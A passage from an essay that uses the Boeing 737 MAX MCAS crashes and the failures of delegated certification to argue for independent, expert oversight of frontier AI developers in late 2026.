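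The new engines were larger and sat further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS to counteract this by moving the horizontal tail to push the nose down. At first MCAS worked only at high speed, needed two different kinds of measurement to trigger it, and could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and dropped one of the two measurements, so a single faulty sensor could trigger it repeatedly.

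A small late change had turned MCAS from a minor feature into a dangerous one. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that test pilots at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training did not. The FAA agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

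On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesian investigators found that a badly calibrated sensor had triggered MCAS repeatedly. The same aircraft had the same problem the day before, and that crew switched off the automatic control of the tail. Their report left out important details, and the aircraft flew again.

The FAA told pilots how to respond and let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. That December, the FAA estimated that without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. On 10 March 2019, before the new software was ready, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in similar circumstances and killed 157 people, bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346.

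China grounded the aircraft the next day and European regulators the day after that. The FAA followed on 13 March, after most other countries had acted. The grounding covered 387 aircraft and led airlines to cancel many flights, but they had other aircraft to use, which made the decision much easier than if every airliner in the world had been a 737 MAX.

Repairing the MAX took far longer than grounding it. Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors, activate only once per event and leave the pilots enough control to overcome it. The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, after 20 months, and required simulator training. European regulators reviewed the design themselves and waited until January 2021. Chinese airlines did not resume flights until January 2023.

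### Why the checks failed

The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to examine every part of an airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve work on its behalf. According to the inspector general, it initially delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. An FAA office of about 45 people oversaw a Boeing unit of about 1,500.

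The people doing the checking depended on Boeing for their careers. The House committee obtained a company survey from 2016. Of the Boeing employees with this authority who responded, 39 per cent said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee blamed Boeing's assumptions and secrecy as well as "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA.

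A panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities similarly found in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently, and that checking each change to an old design separately could miss how the changes affected the whole aircraft. The 737 also shows the risk of small steps, because Boeing had updated it many times over half a century, and each update relied on approvals for the earlier ones.

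Inquiries disagreed about delegation. A committee appointed by the transportation secretary reported in January 2020 that the delegation system was sound and that more FAA involvement would not necessarily have led to a different result. A regulator does need the manufacturer's knowledge, and delegation was common during the decades when flying became safer. But the FAA had delegated so much that it could no longer tell when to look more closely.

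### What worked, and why rivals mattered

The decisive evidence of the fault in MCAS came from accident investigators, not from Airbus. These investigators work separately from the regulators who approve aircraft. Under international rules, the country where an accident happens leads the investigation and the country that designed the aircraft takes part, so neither Boeing nor the FAA could decide what the Indonesian report would contain. In the United States, NASA has also collected confidential reports of near misses from crews since 1976, so investigators needn't wait for a crash.

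When the FAA hesitated, foreign regulators provided a second chance to correct the mistake, because they could ground the MAX in their own airspace without American permission. They also conducted separate reviews, which put pressure on Boeing to satisfy more than one authority.

Rivals probably helped indirectly here. The FAA's main partners in reviewing the repaired aircraft were the European Union, Canada and Brazil, which all have aircraft industries. A country that builds airliners has engineers who can judge airliners built elsewhere. This supports Hadshar and Davidson's worry about expertise, though not in the way they describe. If all frontier work were merged into one project, other governments could have the right to inspect it but too few people who understood what they were seeing.

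### AI developers in late 2026

| What helped in aviation | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Accident investigators with legal powers | METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in but cannot compel a company to give evidence |
| Incident reports that the whole industry can learn from | Companies publish some incidents; laws require reports to governments |
| Official approval before use | Developers mostly test their own models; early access for the US government is voluntary |
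| Several capable national regulators | The EU can order a withdrawal, but few governments have enough specialists |
| Authority to ground a design | The US used it in June 2026, without publishing its evidence |

AI developers rely even more than Boeing did on checking their own work, because in most cases no regulator has to approve a model. In September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed an accord with President Trump on "super intelligence", his new term for AI. Mascellino reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) that under the accord, companies that train frontier models should have internal controls, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to make sure that problems get fixed. The accord is voluntary, although Trump called it morally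 binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

The outside auditor is an improvement on purely internal checks. But the accord creates no public regulator that the auditor must answer to, so a company could ignore an unwelcome finding. Boeing's experience is a reason to doubt that a board committee is enough. Its board set up a permanent safety committee in 2019, but in January 2024 a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight because workers had left out four bolts.

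The US government would have trouble replacing these checks with its own. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) notes that the new body has no statutory authority. Government testers also depend on the companies for access to unreleased models, and Anthropic has promised them computing power for their tests. Officials may reasonably accept such help, as the FAA accepted Boeing's, but they need enough staff and computers of their own to repeat the most important tests.

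Other governments want a more formal system. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). This would keep several developers but put them under the same inspectors. That is closer to how aviation works than a merger would be, and no government would have to inspect a project it owned.

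Such inspectors would need experience training large models, which is scarce outside a few companies. The European laboratory could provide some of it. Its initial €1 billion is far less than the $244 billion a year in Berg and Ho's estimate, so it is unlikely to match the largest American runs soon. But engineers who had trained smaller models there would be much better able to question a company's account of a large one.
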